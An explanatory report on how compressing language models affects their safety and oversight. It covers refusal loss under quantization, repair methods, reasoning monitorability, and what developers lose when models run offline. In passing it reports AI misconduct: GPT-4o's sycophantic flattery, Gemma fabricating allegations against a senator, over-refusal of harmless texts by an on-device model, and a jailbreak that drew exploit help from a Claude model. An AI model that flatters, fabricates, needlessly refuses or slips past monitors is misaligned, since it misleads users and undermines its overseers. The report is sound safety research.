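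Training to a target length made the model less safe on harmful requests but improved its accuracy and its recognition of unanswerable questions. Safety fell by 10 percentage points, or 40 of 400 requests, which is unlikely to be chance. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the same method barely changed safety but reduced the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised from 51.0% to 34.6%.

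Of these tests, the agent test is the closest to what an assistant does when it operates other software. Its tasks require several steps and tools, and a safe model should refuse them. The rise from 55.5% to 61.7% is weak evidence, because the test contains only 44 distinct tasks, each in four versions. Zeng and colleagues left out smaller models, whose inability to complete the tasks would have looked like safety. Tests of agents on phones will face the same problem. The comparison included no quantized models, so it doesn't show how quantization affects an agent.

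The language scores measure accuracy rather than refusal, and the evidence on refusal outside English is mostly indirect. *QuantiBias* reports that the study of critical weight protection mentioned earlier found that quantization did the most damage in languages other than English. The experiment with o1-mini tested harmful prompts in ten languages, but it concerned distillation. English tests alone don't show that a build will refuse the same requests in Arabic or Japanese.

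### Written reasoning and deception

Written reasoning gives a person or a monitoring model a chance to notice why a model chose an answer, provided that the text reflects what influenced the decision. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured this in three models before and after training them to reason more briefly. Other models predicted each model's answers to related questions, with and without seeing its reasoning. The score is the share of possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

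score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions improve from 70% to 80% correct, for instance, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 comparisons, mostly because models answered the same question less consistently. Shorter reasoning wasn't the main cause. Cutting Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% reduced its score from 38.4% to around 21%, but another method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. Before training, Olmo3-7B almost always predicted diabetes from a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning stated this. Afterwards, its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level.

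Lewis-Lim et al. also added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular diagnosis. A monitor given only the reasoning could usually still detect when a cue had changed the answer, except after very heavy shortening.

Quantization can instead lengthen a model's reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that heavily quantized models often reached a correct answer midway through their reasoning but failed to settle on it, and so wrote longer, more hesitant text. Discouraging 50 words and phrases associated with this hesitation shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23%. The extra text doesn't necessarily make a model easier to monitor, because it may reveal little about what determined the final answer.

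None of these experiments tests whether a compressed model conceals its goals, deliberately deceives a user or behaves better when it appears to be under test. The tests with misleading cues come closest, but they used models with shortened reasoning, not rounded weights. Results on refusing single harmful requests are no substitute, since a model can refuse every such request and still mislead the person using it. An attacker can also use quantization to make the model a user deploys behave differently from the one the user evaluated, as in work by Egashira and colleagues (2024) cited in *QuantiBias*.

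## Can safety be kept during compression or restored afterwards?

Several methods preserve some of a model's refusals during compression or restore them afterwards. Most add a safety goal to a procedure that otherwise has none. They work well on harmful prompts in published tests, but few of those tests include harmless prompts that look dangerous, so a model that simply refused more often would also do well.

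### What the usual objective leaves out

Let *W* stand for a layer's weights, *X* for the signals that reach the layer when the tool runs its sample text, and Q for rounding. GPTQ and many similar methods look for rounded weights that minimise

error = ‖*WX* − Q(*W*)*X*‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the layer's output before and after rounding. Methods that also round the signals use Q(*X*) in the second term.

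This formula counts error equally across the sample text. If refusals made up 1% of the text and had ten times the error of the rest, the total error would be only about 9% higher than if the error were the same throughout. Many samples contain no refusals, so adding some would be the simplest remedy. The methods below go further by changing the formula, leaving some weights unrounded, or retraining the model.

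### Steering away from the pre-trained model

The pre-trained version of a chat model has had little safety training. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use it as an example of what the compressed model should not become. Their loss is

*L* = KL(original, build) − 0.75 × KL(pre-trained, build),

where KL is the measure of difference used earlier as the distillation loss. The first term pulls the build towards the original on the 500 tokens that the original considers most likely. The other term pushes the build away from the pre-trained model on the 500 tokens where that model and the original disagree most.

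The method uses this loss to choose how to rotate and rescale the weights before rounding. These operations don't change the unrounded model's output, but they affect the errors that rounding introduces. The method needs only 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no harmful prompts. For Llama-2-7B it took 26 minutes on a data-centre chip, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant, the method it extends.

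Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is much harsher than rounding the weights alone. Their main results are accuracies on SafetyBench, in percent:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| GPTQ | 36.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| OSTQuant with the new loss | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

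SafetyBench uses 11,435 multiple-choice questions, so it tests whether a model can pick out the safe answer, not whether it refuses a harmful request. The GPTQ builds had such high perplexity that they were probably useless for any task. The gain over OSTQuant on Qwen2 is small enough to be chance. The gain on Llama-3.1 is larger, but Wee and colleagues chose the 0.75 and the 500 tokens using SafetyBench scores from that same model, and neighbouring settings scored between 58.1% and 59.7%. They also report that their Qwen2 build resisted AdvBench attacks better than the other quantized builds, which is more direct evidence about refusal than the SafetyBench scores.

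The loss can be lower for a build that refuses more often than the original model, which could cause over-refusal. Wee and colleagues argue that a loss of this kind is lowest when the build matches the original, but an example contradicts this. Suppose the original opens its reply to some request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the pre-trained model uses them 20% and 80% of the time. A build that matches the original has a loss of −1.02, while one that says "Sorry" 99% of the time has a lower loss of −2.24. The method can change only how the weights round, which limits how far a build can drift toward refusal. Testing harmless prompts that look dangerous would reveal any drift, but the evaluation covers only safety questions, harmful prompts and ordinary tasks.

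### Training data can do more damage than rounding

Some quantization methods continue to train the model, and the training data can then matter more than the number of bits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, applied three such methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which originally gave harmful answers to 0.3% of harmful requests. They trained on ordinary conversations, on ten examples that teach the model to obey absolutely, or on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version then answered:

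| Version | Ordinary conversations | Ten obedience examples | Ten harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, same training | not given | 68.2 | 50.0 |
| AQLM, 4-bit | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 41.7 | 76.7 | 83.2 |

The 16-bit model also lost most of its refusals after training on the obedience examples and half of them after training on the harmful examples. The 8-bit QLoRA builds did nearly as badly as the 4-bit ones. Most of the damage in those two columns therefore came from the training. Training on ordinary conversations probably did much of the harm in the other column, but there is no 16-bit figure to show how much. The test instructions also told the model to always do what users ask, and in the obedience test to do so without deviation. These instructions would make any weakness look worse.

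These results don't show how the sample text for GPTQ or AWQ affects refusals, because those methods use the text to guide rounding, not to train the model to imitate it. When Chen and colleagues varied the sampling settings to elicit harmful answers, the rate was 42.4% for the AWQ model and 25.1% for the original, an increase of about 17 points. The original's lower rate of 0.3% comes from an easier test, so it isn't a fair baseline for the AWQ figure.

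### Patching a quantized model

Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues' repair method, trains the quantized model to prefer the original model's answers to its own. It gives each prompt to both models and labels the original's answer as better. It then scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how strongly the model's answers depend on that weight. During training, it changes only the highest-scoring weights and rounds the changes to the quantized model's low-bit format.

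For a 4-bit build of Llama-2-7B-Chat that answered 42.2% of harmful requests, the result depended on how many weights the method could change:

| Share of weights changed | Harmful requests answered | Time on data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 hours |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 hours |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 hours |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 hours |

Chen and colleagues describe the selected weights as a small, safety-critical part of the model, but they select 60% of the weights by default, and patching only the top fifth left many refusals unrepaired. Selecting weights mainly saves time. In a separate comparison, ordinary preference training and Q-resafe both brought a QLoRA build down to 2.4%, but preference training took 3.8 hours and Q-resafe took 1.2.

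The patch used ordinary conversations, so the model can't have memorised the test prompts. It worked less well after deliberately harmful training. A build trained on ten harmful examples still answered 13.5% of harmful requests after the patch, compared with 71% to 85% without it.

### Restoring refusals while quantizing

A company that fine-tunes a chat model for its own purposes can weaken the model's refusals before it compresses anything. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use the quantization step to repair this damage. They first go back to the chat model as it was before fine-tuning and train a simple classifier for each layer, which separates the activations for harmful prompts from those for harmless ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model with a different goal for each kind of prompt. For harmless prompts, they minimise the usual error in each layer's output.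 For harmful prompts, they minimise

penalty = log(1 + exp(−*d*)),

where *d* is the classifier's score, positive on the harmful side. The penalty is 2.13 when *d* is −2, and 0.13 when *d* is 2. Minimising it moves the activations for harmful prompts back to the region where the earlier model refused.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on instructions, 10% of which were harmful, and then repaired the models' safety with both weights and activations at 8 bits. The share of harmful answers fell from 44.2% to 8.7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.5 to 2.3 points. The procedure needs about 7 GB of graphics memory for a 7-billion-weight model and takes 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. It uses 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, but no example refusals.

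The repair is weaker at the precision most people use. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, 13.6% of the Llama model's answers were still harmful, and its accuracy was 45.4%, about 3 points below the fine-tuned model's. With 4 bits for both, harmful answers fell to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4% and the text became less coherent. Tan and colleagues don't count this drop in harmful answers as a safety improvement.

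Their classifiers learned from ordinary instructions and openly harmful requests. That training doesn't cover harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, so the classifiers could easily label them as harmful. The published tests cover harmful prompts and the tasks used for fine-tuning, so they wouldn't detect the resulting over-refusal.

### Leaving critical weights unrounded

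A more direct approach leaves the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* scores each weight as

score = sensitivity on harmful prompts − sensitivity on general text,

where sensitivity is the average squared gradient over 128 examples. It adds a similar score for stereotypes, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

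Exempting 60% of the weights from compression gives up much of the benefit. The average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 11 GB, compared with 16 GB for the original and 4 GB at 4 bits. The file also has to record which weights are exempt. An ordinary 8-bit build would be smaller, and such builds rarely lost refusals in the audits described earlier. Exempting only 20% of the weights would reduce the average to 6.4 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, that version did about as well as the 60% version on two sets of harmful prompts, although its SafetyBench score was 2.7 points below the original's.

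The same paper provides some of the missing evidence on languages other than English. The table shows the percentage of safe answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the same 315 harmful prompts in three languages:

| Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| AWQ with protected weights | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |

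Ordinary quantization reduced safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English, and the original model was already far less safe in those languages. The result in the last row is hard to explain as preserved safety. Returning 60% of the weights to their original values should make the build more like the original, yet it gave safe answers to nearly three times as many Arabic prompts as the original did. Rounding the other 40% may have pushed this model towards refusal by chance, as the rounding errors did in Kaya's Llama build. The gains in Qwen2.5-7B were much smaller, at 8 to 9 points in Korean and Arabic.

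The protected Llama did better than the original on a test of general helpfulness, so it didn't start refusing ordinary English requests wholesale. The test doesn't measure whether it refuses harmless questions in Korean or Arabic. As a control, the researchers reversed the score and protected the weights that matter most for general text. This made fairness worse than plain AWQ did, so the choice of weights seems to matter, at least for fairness.

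### Pruning that depends on the prompt

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that prunes a model differently for each batch of prompts. The program runs a small part of the input through the next few layers and compares the activations with stored patterns from harmful and harmless prompts. If the input looks more like the harmful ones, the program makes sure to keep the channels that are most active on harmful prompts. At 30% pruning, for example, it keeps 70 of every 100 channels, choosing 30 by their activity on harmful prompts and the other 40 by the usual measure of importance.

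At that level of pruning, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of prompts from the WildJailbreak set with this safeguard and 38% without it. Patel and colleagues also treated the unpruned model's decisions as correct and measured how often the pruned versions agreed with them. With the safeguard, agreement rose from 62% to 74% in Llama and from 82% to 86% in Qwen2.5-14B. Lost refusals and new refusals both lower agreement, whereas they can cancel out in the refusal rate. The safeguard was only a partial repair, since the protected Llama still disagreed with the original on about a quarter of the prompts.

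The method is less useful for phones than for servers. Any channel may be needed for the next prompt, so the device has to store the whole model, and pruning saves computation but not storage. Patel and colleagues calculated the savings in computation but didn't measure speed. For a device with little storage, removing layers permanently and then healing the model is still more practical.

### Making the original harder to damage

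Developers of open models can't control the builds that other people make. They could, however, train the original so that its refusals tolerate small changes to the weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measure this tolerance with

robustness gap = average of *f*(*θ* + *ρv*) − *f*(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the weights, *f* is the loss on safety examples, *v* is random noise and *ρ* sets its size. If the loss is 1.0 for the trained model and averages 1.6 after the noise, the gap is 0.6. A model with a loss of 1.1 that rises only to 1.2 has slightly worse safety to begin with but a gap of just 0.1.

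Liu and colleagues reduce the gap with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to change the weights without calculating gradients in the usual way. Each step adds a small random change *βv* to the weights, then subtracts it, and compares the two losses:

estimated gradient = [*f*(*θ* + *βv*) − *f*(*θ* − *βv*)] / (2*β*) × *v*.

The training then moves the weights in the direction opposite to this estimate. Because it always measures the loss at disturbed weights, it favours models whose refusals survive disturbance. It converges slowly, so Liu and colleagues use ordinary safety training first and add a few of these steps at the end. They apply the steps mainly to the layers where noise or quantization raises the safety loss most, and report that this makes refusals more robust with modest overhead.

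They also prove that one step reduces the expected gap, but the proof assumes that ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, which real training rarely does. Kaya's results for mirrored rounding errors also suggest that a model with a small robustness gap could still shift noticeably in one particular build, because opposite shifts cancel out in an average over random noise. Using quantization to choose the layers only partly addresses this.

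Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to spread refusal over more of the model. They find the neurons whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording. They then switch these neurons off gradually, starting with the most influential, while training the model on pairs of better and worse answers. By the end, all these neurons are off, and the model has to refuse using the rest. Switching them all off at once would leave little safe behaviour to build on and would weaken the model's other abilities.

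The method reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90% in tests on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Attackers had little success even when they pruned three times as many neurons as they had in the undefended model, and removing the refusal direction also became less effective. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also measure over-refusal, which makes their evaluation more informative than most others here.

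Their attacks target the few neurons that matter most to refusal, whereas quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, regardless of its role in refusal. Giving a model more than one way to refuse could plausibly help against both, but resisting these attacks doesn't establish that a 4-bit build would keep its refusals.

### What developers ship

OpenAI avoided some of these problems with gpt-oss by post-training the models with most of their weights in MXFP4, a low-precision format. According to its documentation, the company ran all its evaluations in the same format, so the safety results apply to the files that people download. Those results may not apply after someone fine-tunes the model or converts it to another format.

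Google's quantization-aware Gemma builds start from a finished 16-bit model. For Gemma 3, Google described about 5,000 steps of further training in which the build learned to match the unrounded model's probabilities, which amounts to distilling a model into a compressed copy of itself. The student starts out almost identical to its teacher, and that should help preserve refusals, but the training prompts still need to include some that the teacher refuses. Chen and colleagues' LLM-QAT builds show that training with simulated rounding doesn't preserve refusals by itself.

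In its June 2026 announcement, Google argues for the Gemma 4 builds on the basis of quality, but Kadadekar's audit suggests that quality results can't replace a safety test at the shipped precision. The same concern applies to Apple's on-device models. The independent audits described earlier include no quantization-aware builds from either company.

### Unfamiliar prompts, other formats and everyday use

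Some repairs also work on prompts that weren't used to create them. Tan and colleagues used harmful prompts from one collection for their repair and tested it on another, and the weight-protection method used AdvBench prompts but improved results on three other sets. However, most of these tests use plain harmful requests. A repair that trains a model on safety or pushes its activations towards refusal could also increase over-refusal, as Nguyen and colleagues' safety training did in Llama-3.1-8B.

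There is less evidence that the repairs work across formats. Q-resafe has the broadest results, and with NF4 it cut harmful answers from 23.9% to 5.5%. The weight-protection method helped much less with GPTQ, where harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B fell from 15.0% to 13.7%, a difference of four prompts in 300. None of these experiments used GGUF files. Four of the five compression methods were tested on Llama 2, released in 2023, and none were tested on a model released in 2026.

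The common tools for making builds don't seem to include these methods, and there are practical reasons for this. GGUF sets one precision for a whole matrix, so it can't store individual 16-bit weights among 4-bit ones. Wee and colleagues' loss needs the pre-trained version of the model, which developers don't always release. Q-resafe needs the original model, suitable data and a training set-up, while most people who publish builds only run a conversion program.

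Someone whose build refuses too little can usually take the easier option of trying another build of the same model. The change in refusals depends on the exact rounding errors, so a different 4-bit method may not cause the same fault. An 8-bit build, if it fits on the device, very probably won't have it. The replacement needs the same prompt-by-prompt comparison with the original, on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

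## What oversight is lost when a model cannot contact its developer?

A developer can test and repair a build before release, but some faults appear only when people use it. If the model runs in the developer's own data centre, staff can see these faults and correct them for everyone. They cannot see or correct faults in a copy that never contacts the developer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists six safeguards in one of its safety reports: real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, access controls, a bug bounty (which pays people who find ways around the protections), threat intelligence and rapid response. A developer that can contact its model can also replace or withdraw it if it is faulty, and collect incident reports. Of all these, only the bug bounty works nearly as well for disconnected copies, because researchers can test their own copies, but the developer cannot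 send the resulting fixes to copies that are offline.

### Classifiers that change after release

Developers often set the classifiers in a safety stack to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who finds a small gap can get only those requests through. They can also retrain a classifier without changing the main model.

Anthropic did this twice for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and had it ready when the model returned on 1 July from a suspension. The bypass was mild, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the new classifier also flags harmless coding requests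 more often. But every user's protection had changed within about three weeks of release.

The second change corrected the opposite fault. Fable 5 originally sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

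An offline copy's trained refusals, and any guard model that the app maker installed, stay the same until somebody replaces the files. If someone later publishes a trick that gets past them, it will work until then. Excessive caution persists too. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the on-device model that Apple lets app developers use. It refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts, and Apple's more permissive setting made no difference. App developers can't retrain that model, so they have to work around the fault or wait for Apple to fix it.

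### Logs, investigations and bans

Many harmful projects consist of requests that look ordinary individually. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company looks for such projects. Detection tools, staff and outside partners flag suspicious activity, and investigators work out what the person was doing and, if possible, who they were. Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its safeguards.

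Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, investigators found several clusters of accounts, each run with its own tools and routines. They compared the clusters' methods and aims and linked them to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. They couldn't have made that connection from one cluster's logs. Companies also share information with each other. For example, the investigation of a scam network in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

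Developers can learn from the accounts they ban. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Bans don't stop everyone. In one case in the September report, attackers used a stolen access key to run Claude on a victim's account for about three weeks. A ban still forces an attacker to find another way in, but someone who runs a model offline has no account for the developer to ban.

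OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that shows the limits of this kind of monitoring. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running locally.

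Because the user came back to ChatGPT, OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead. It had no logs from the local models and knew about them only from the user's descriptions. The evidence doesn't establish whether a local model helped with the campaign. The campaign reached very few people, and the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit view counts.

### Rollback and withdrawal

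In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

| Day | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release and began monitoring early use |
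| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The whole episode took about five days, in a service that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used each week.

Testing before release had not prevented the flattery. The automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. An offline copy of the same update could have passed the same tests, and it would have kept flattering its user until somebody replaced it.

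Correcting a fault can take longer when the model runs on phones. In December 2024, Apple's notification summaries turned a BBC headline into the false claim that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had shot himself. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, believed that Apple's 3-billion-weight model produced these summaries on the phone. The BBC complained to Apple. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reported that on 16 January 2025 Apple released a test version of an update that disabled the summaries for news apps, and that it planned to send the update to all users later. The delay may have been due more to Apple's decisions than to the technology, but the correction also depended on each phone installing the update.

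The developer of an open model can stop distributing it but can't delete the copies on other people's computers. In November 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its site for trying out models, after Gemma fabricated criminal allegations against US Senator Marsha Blackburn. Google said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, not for answering factual questions (Fortune, 2025). Developers could still use it through Google's programming interface (Android Authority, 2025). In a press release, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn objected that developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications. She also told Google to shut its models down until it could control them, but Google had no way to do that for copies of Gemma that others had already downloaded.

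### Failures too rare to notice on one device

Suppose a model fails badly in one of every 100,000 conversations, for example by encouraging someone who is planning to hurt themselves. If conversations are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−*n* / 100,000).

The table uses invented but plausible numbers, with 10 conversations a day on each device:

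| Source of conversations | Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device, one year | 3,650 | 0.04 | 3.6% |
| A test before release | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 devices in a group of clinics, one year | 365,000 | 3.7 | 97% |
| A large online service, one day | 10 million | 100 | practically 100% |

It takes about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The online service handles that many in 43 minutes, while a single device would take 82 years.

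A million offline devices also have 10 million conversations a day between them, so they produce the same 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. About 35,800 owners would see a failure, and only about 650 of them would see more than one. Nearly everyone affected would have reason to think it was a fluke. In practice, failures cluster, because someone who often discusses the subject that triggers the fault will see it more often. That person may notice a pattern but still won't know whether it affects anyone else.

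Pooled data also make it possible to detect a change. If an update doubles the failure rate, the service's daily failure count rises from about 100 to about 200. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10 by chance, so the increase is obvious within a day. With a thousand devices, the expected monthly count rises only from 3 to 6, and a month with 6 or more failures would occur about 8% of the time even if the failure rate had not changed.

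These calculations assume that someone recognises the failures. Suppose an automatic detector catches half of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. The service would get 50 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. Investigators could still find the fault if the 50 conversations had something in common, such as a topic or a phrase. With the same detector, the owner of one device would get three or four false alarms a year and a correct one about every 55 years, with no other correct alarms to compare it to.

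A single user can miss even frequent failures. In a test by Pandey and colleagues, Apple's model confidently answered 69% of 110 questions that rested on a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. The researchers also took 3,019 of the model's high-confidence answers, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and used a classifier to try to tell right from wrong by 15 features a user could see, including length, readability and hedging. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A user who knows the subject can spot a wrong answer, but other users get little warning from how it reads. A developer with logs could check a sample of answers against reliable sources.

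More data doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing. OpenAI had feedback from a trial group before it released the sycophantic update, but that feedback mostly recorded whether people liked the replies, and people often like replies that flatter them.

### Degrees of disconnection

How much oversight remains depends on what can reach the device and what can leave it:

| Situation | How a correction arrives | What the developer learns | Whether the developer can withdraw the copy |
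|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional contact, as with most phones | The device downloads it after reconnecting | Whatever the software sends, with a delay | Usually, once the device reconnects |
| Updates by hand, as on an air-gapped network | Someone carries it in | What the operator chooses to report | Only if the operator cooperates |
| No contact after installation | It doesn't, unless someone reinstalls the software | Nothing | No |
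| Open weights on someone else's computer | The user has to find and install it | Usually nothing | No |

Occasional contact preserves most oversight functions but delays them. A phone that reconnects every evening can receive a new classifier within a day, but that classifier arrives too late to block a harmful conversation from that afternoon.

*Aletheia* (2026) presents a completely disconnected system that helps clinics with few resources diagnose patients. A script downloads the 1.93 GB model once and checks the file's size and type. After that, the software never opens an outgoing connection, and no setting changes this. It has no mechanism for updates, rollback or usage reports. The paper leaves these for later work because a clinic without a dependable connection can't rely on a mechanism that needs one, and because sending data out from a clinical tool raises governance questions.

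Open weights are a separate case because the developer may have no control over them even on a computer that is always online. If someone downloads Gemma and runs it on a rented server, Google has no way to reach that copy.

### How long old versions stay in use

No one appears to have published figures on how long devices keep outdated models. The nearest evidence is about the software that runs the models. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year from February 2025 and found 152,137 addresses where anyone could access the program Ollama. For each of five security flaws, they identified the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the year. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and the rest still ran a version without the fix.

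The share of servers with outdated versions often fell anyway, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software. But the share of servers with one serious flaw, which let attackers run their own code, rose from 7.9% to 9.3%. The most common version over the year dated from 2024 and lacked the fix for that flaw.

These figures probably overstate the neglect. The scan tracked addresses, so a server that upgraded and changed its address counted as one that had disappeared. People who leave a server open to the internet are also likely to be less careful than most. But these machines were online and the update was free, so the lack of a connection can't explain why so few owners installed it. Updating an offline machine requires the same attention from its owner, and someone also has to bring the file to it.

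Many phones also run outdated software. According to Google figures in heise online's *New numbers on version distribution*, 7.5% of Android devices run Android 16, the newest version, and 19.3% run Android 15. *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* (Jungco, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Android devices no longer receive critical security updates. Most of those phones are too old to run Google's newest on-device model, so the figure is weak evidence about models in use today, but it suggests that current phones, and the models on them, may also stop receiving updates as they age.

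### What users gain by running a model locally

The monitoring that catches criminals also exposes private conversations. OpenAI reported in February that some users in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice, which it had to examine conversations about tax to learn. People also ask about their illnesses and marriages, and a government with access to such logs could use them to find dissidents as easily as a company uses them to find fraudsters. When a model runs offline, its developer never receives the conversations and so can't read them, lose them to a hacker or hand them over.

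Privacy matters especially in medicine. *MindGap* (2026), which proposes a conversational system for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, argues that clinics and armed forces need to do considerable work to comply with patient data rules if they use cloud-based systems for mental health care. The proposed system would keep its model and session records on the phone. Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy, because the surrounding app can still upload records. *Aletheia* prevents this by never sending its stored cases anywhere. Li and colleagues add that local models can help organisations meet data sovereignty rules, which restrict where data may go.

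Local models also keep working when the network fails, an advantage that *lm-Meter* (2025) mentions alongside privacy. A rural clinic may have to choose between an unsupervised assistant and none. But *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), which tested a maternal-health assistant on phones, cautions that the full version doesn't run on less capable devices, and lists how to update the assistant's medical knowledge as one of the questions for real use. An offline assistant that isn't updated can keep giving advice that doctors have since abandoned.

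A developer's power to withdraw a model is also a risk to the people who depend on it. A hospital can avoid this risk by running a local copy. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Most users didn't get Fable 5 back until July.

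Some oversight functions need to know what users write, while others need only to deliver a file:

| Function | What has to leave the device | Conflict with privacy |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier, patch or rollback | At most a request for the file | Very little |
| Withdrawal of a faulty version | At most a request for the current status | Very little, but the user loses control |
| Voluntary incident report | A conversation that the user chooses to send | Little |
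| Count of suspected failures | Numbers without the text | Some, especially if they identify the device |
| Suspension of a user | An identity and evidence of misuse | Serious |
| Detection of misuse across accounts | Conversations or detailed records of them | Serious |

Privacy is a strong reason not to collect logs but a weak reason to do without updates, because a device can download a corrected model without uploading any conversations. On an air-gapped network, a person can carry the file in without taking anything out. Detecting misuse is harder to reconcile with privacy, because the people investigators most want to find won't volunteer their conversations.

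Voluntary reports can recover some of the information developers lose when they stop collecting logs. In the example with a million devices, if one in 100 affected users reported the failure, the developer would receive about one report a day, enough to reveal a recurring fault within weeks. This works for failures that people recognise, such as an insult or a dangerous suggestion, but it would miss most of the confident errors that Pandey and colleagues found, because few users would notice them.

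## What safeguards can run on the device itself?

An app maker can install a small guard model on the device, and Apple and Google already put similar filters around the models they supply with phones. A local filter can replace the classifiers in a data centre, but not the staff who read logs, notice patterns and retrain the classifiers. Whoever controls the device can usually disable a local filter, so it mainly protects people who want it, such as patients using a clinic's assistant.

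### A guard model that fits on a phone

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) describes a guard model that Meta released for phones in 2024. The guard reads either the user's prompt alone or the prompt together with the main model's reply, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", it adds the numbers of the relevant harm categories. On a Motorola phone, the guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce the first token and then wrote at least 30 per second. Because a verdict takes only a few tokens, nearly all the delay came before the first one.

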